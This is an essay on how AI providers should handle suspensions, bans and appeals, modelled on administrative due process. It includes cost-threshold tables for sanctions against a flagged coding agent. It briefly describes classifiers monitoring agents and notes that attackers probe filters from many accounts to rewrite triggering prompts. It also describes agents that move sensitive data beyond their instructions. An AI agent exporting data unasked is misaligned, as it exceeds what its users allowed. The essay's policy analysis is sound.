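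Eldridge lost, but he had received more procedural protection than most banned AI users get. Before stopping his payments, the agency told him its tentative conclusion and the reasons for it, and offered him time to send more evidence.

The Court designed the test for typical cases, and Eldridge's wasn't typical. Justice Brennan pointed out in his dissent that the family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and all had to sleep in one bed. Providers can avoid some of this problem because they can see which accounts belong to businesses or run agents all day. Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, objects that the test emphasises technique over questions of value, a criticism that also applies to the ban threshold. *Adaptable Due Process* argues that the balance may need revising when circumstances change, for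 instance when welfare agencies cut off people's benefits through automated decisions that are hard to challenge. By the same reasoning, a provider that replaces human reviewers with software should reconsider whether its appeals are still good enough.

### One flagged agent and four possible sanctions

Suppose a software firm has 40 developers who use coding agents. One agent is building a tool that exports customer records in bulk, and the provider's classifier flags it as possible data theft. The developer may be doing ordinary work or stealing the data, or a thief may be using the firm's key. A real theft would cause $50,000 in harm, while a wrongful restriction would cost the firm $100 for every hour a developer can't work.

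| Sanction | Effect on an innocent firm | *C* | *e* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the request | One developer loses 12 minutes | $20 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Pause the key | Five developers who share it lose an hour each | $500 | 0.4 | 2.4% |
| Suspend one user | One developer loses a day | $800 | 0.4 | 3.8% |
| Ban the firm | Forty developers lose two days each | $64,000 | 0.5 | 72% |

These thresholds compare each sanction with doing nothing, which makes the ban look better than it is, because the provider could prevent almost as much harm by suspending only the one user. Compared with that suspension, banning the firm prevents another $5,000 of harm if the theft is real and costs another $63,200 if it isn't, so the provider should be about 93% sure of the theft before banning the firm. The required certainty would fall to 11% if the possible harm were $5 million, as it might be if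 the agent were attacking a hospital.

Pausing the key and suspending the developer are about equally effective here, but against different people. Pausing the key stops a thief who has copied it, but a dishonest developer can switch to another key. Suspending the developer prevents that, but the thief can still use the copied key. If the provider can't tell which person it is dealing with, it can do both for a few hours and still harm the firm far less than a ban would.

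OpenAI's rules for its strongest cybersecurity models come fairly close to matching the sanction to the risk. A restricted firm would lose access only to those models, apparently for seven days unless support restores it sooner. If that slows each of 40 developers by an hour a day, at $100 an hour, the firm loses $20,000 over five working days. If the firm had sent an identifier for each user, OpenAI could restrict just one developer, at a cost of $500. Identifiers also work through some intermediaries. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026) describes how a company that reaches several providers through Vercel's service can pass identifiers on to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

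But a narrow sanction can still be severe. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says that OpenAI first responds to suspicious biological and chemical requests by delaying the answer while the system runs another check. If an organisation repeatedly reaches high risk levels, it gets an error and a warning email, and usually has about seven days before it loses access to the model. A single user whose identifier OpenAI blocks for a "high confidence" violation is worse off in one respect, because OpenAI currently can't unblock an identifier. The organisation could give a wrongly blocked customer a new identifier, but OpenAI also asks organisations to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

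If the agent copied the records without anyone asking it to, none of the four sanctions fits well. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* describes a better response. OpenAI can pause a single conversation when an agent running on one of its Astra models may have misread its instructions and is moving sensitive data or making destructive changes. The user can read what the system found and sometimes let the agent continue. OpenAI tells users that a pause doesn't necessarily mean the agent made a mistake. In the API, however, a stopped conversation can't resume, so the firm may have to start the task again.

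### Making suspensions less harmful

Suspending a company's accounts can disrupt its operations even if access returns within a day. In April, Anthropic suspended Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm with more than 60 accounts. According to Tom's Hardware, Belo regained access after 15 hours. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) lists the case as an AI incident. Patricio Molina, a Belo executive, said that staff had lost their integrations and conversation histories as well as the model, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation*. The firm could appeal only through a web form. Molina also complained publicly on X, but it's unclear whether this sped up the reversal.

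Interim suspensions should have an end date. If a provider had to confirm each one within 24 hours or lift it, the user's loss would be limited and the provider would bear the consequences of delay. Lifting a suspension automatically would be too risky when the suspicion concerns something like a biological weapon. In those cases, if the deadline is missed, a senior employee could be required to decide that day. OpenAI already distinguishes temporary safety suspensions from permanent closures in its notices and appeals, so users can at least tell which they face.

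A named contact would help in cases like Belo's. Anthropic requires firms to name a security contact if they want to use its special cybersecurity access in work for their own customers. Providers could ask every business customer for a contact, and give larger customers the name of someone to call at the provider. In the coding example, a ten-minute call could establish whether the firm had ordered the export tool. The person who answers might be the one stealing the data, so the provider should call a contact it has had on file for some time.

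Users should normally be able to export their data during a suspension, since most of it is their own work and withholding it prevents little harm. The provider can keep back the flagged conversations, which might contain working malware, and release the rest. It also shouldn't delete anything while an appeal is open, because the logs may be the only evidence that the user was innocent.

Refunds cover only a small part of the loss. A developer on a $200 monthly plan who loses two days would get back about $13 but lose $1,600 of work. Anthropic also decides whether it owes subscribers anything, because they get no refund if it finds a violation. Compensation for wrongful suspensions, even capped at a few months of fees, would give providers a reason to include *C* in their decisions.

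The person who reviews an appeal shouldn't be the one who made the decision, and should be able to reverse it. In *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, a poster on OpenAI's forum suspected that someone had misused one of their company's API keys. OpenAI rejected the appeal with a standard reply, and the poster believed that software had handled both the flag and the appeal. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company was innocent, but a reviewer could have checked whether the flagged requests came through one key and from an unfamiliar address, and if so, disabled only that key.

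### Do reasons help abusers?

Providers have a legitimate reason to withhold some details, because an attacker who learns which sentence triggered a classifier can rewrite it and try again from another account. But a refusal to explain harms innocent users more than attackers, who already know what their accounts were doing. The developer who posted *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement* had explained a whole project in an appeal. The reply didn't identify the prompt, the rule, or what to avoid in future.

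A provider can often explain what it thinks happened without revealing how it found out. A notice that said "Suspected bulk theft of customer data, on Tuesday, through this key" would let the software firm find the export tool or the thief, but wouldn't reveal the classifier's wording or threshold. OpenAI already gives developers explanations of this kind when its system suspects that an agent has misread its instructions. According to OpenAI's *Safety*, each alert names one of four types, such as a possibly unintended data transfer, and normally includes a "customer-safe description". Notices of warnings and deactivations also have a field for the reason, but it can be empty.

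Telling a user even the date and API key involved in a violation can help someone who opens hundreds of accounts to test the filters. A provider could tell new accounts with no history of ordinary use only the category of violation. It could give established customers more detail, because they have more to lose and are less likely to be testing the filters.

Some evidence is too sensitive to show the user, for example because it would expose an informant or another company's investigation. A provider could adapt an arrangement described in *Mathews*, in which benefit recipients couldn't read the medical reports in their own files but could choose a representative to read them, even a friend or relative. It couldn't let suspected hackers choose who reads the evidence, but it could appoint an independent reviewer to read all of it and look for an innocent explanation. The reviewer might miss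 a mistake that the user would have noticed immediately, so providers should do this only when telling the user even a category would reveal too much.

### Can people review every appeal?

Human review is manageable for appeals, despite the other common objection, that it doesn't scale. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. At 10 minutes each, reading them all would take about 66,000 hours, or some 74 reviewers working 900 hours each over the half-year. At $50,000 per reviewer for that period, the total would be $3.7 million, or a little over $9 per appeal.

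A reviewer can settle a dispute about where someone lives in ten minutes, but one about months of an agent's logs takes longer. If reviews averaged 30 minutes, Anthropic would need about 221 reviewers. Clearer reasons and an easier form would also lead more people to appeal, and if appeals doubled, Anthropic would need twice as many reviewers. A company with millions of customers could still realistically employ that many.

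Sudden waves of appeals are harder to handle. The 74 reviewers could decide about 3,000 appeals per working day. If a faulty filter produced 50,000 at once, they would need more than three weeks to clear them, even if they did nothing else. A team a quarter larger would need about three months to clear them alongside its usual work. A provider should therefore look for a common cause first and restore the accounts together, as OpenAI did in June.

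Language models can also save reviewers time. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes systems in which a chatbot asks users for context and summarises their answers for a human reviewer. A summary could leave out a detail that clears the user, so the reviewer should also see the user's own words and the flagged passage. Software can group near-identical appeals from abusers before a person reviews them.

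The objection is much stronger against human review *before* every ban, because there are nearly 29 bans for each appeal. Providers can reserve advance review for accounts that have a long history, paying customers or running agents, where a wrongful ban does the most harm and there is enough evidence for a reviewer to read.
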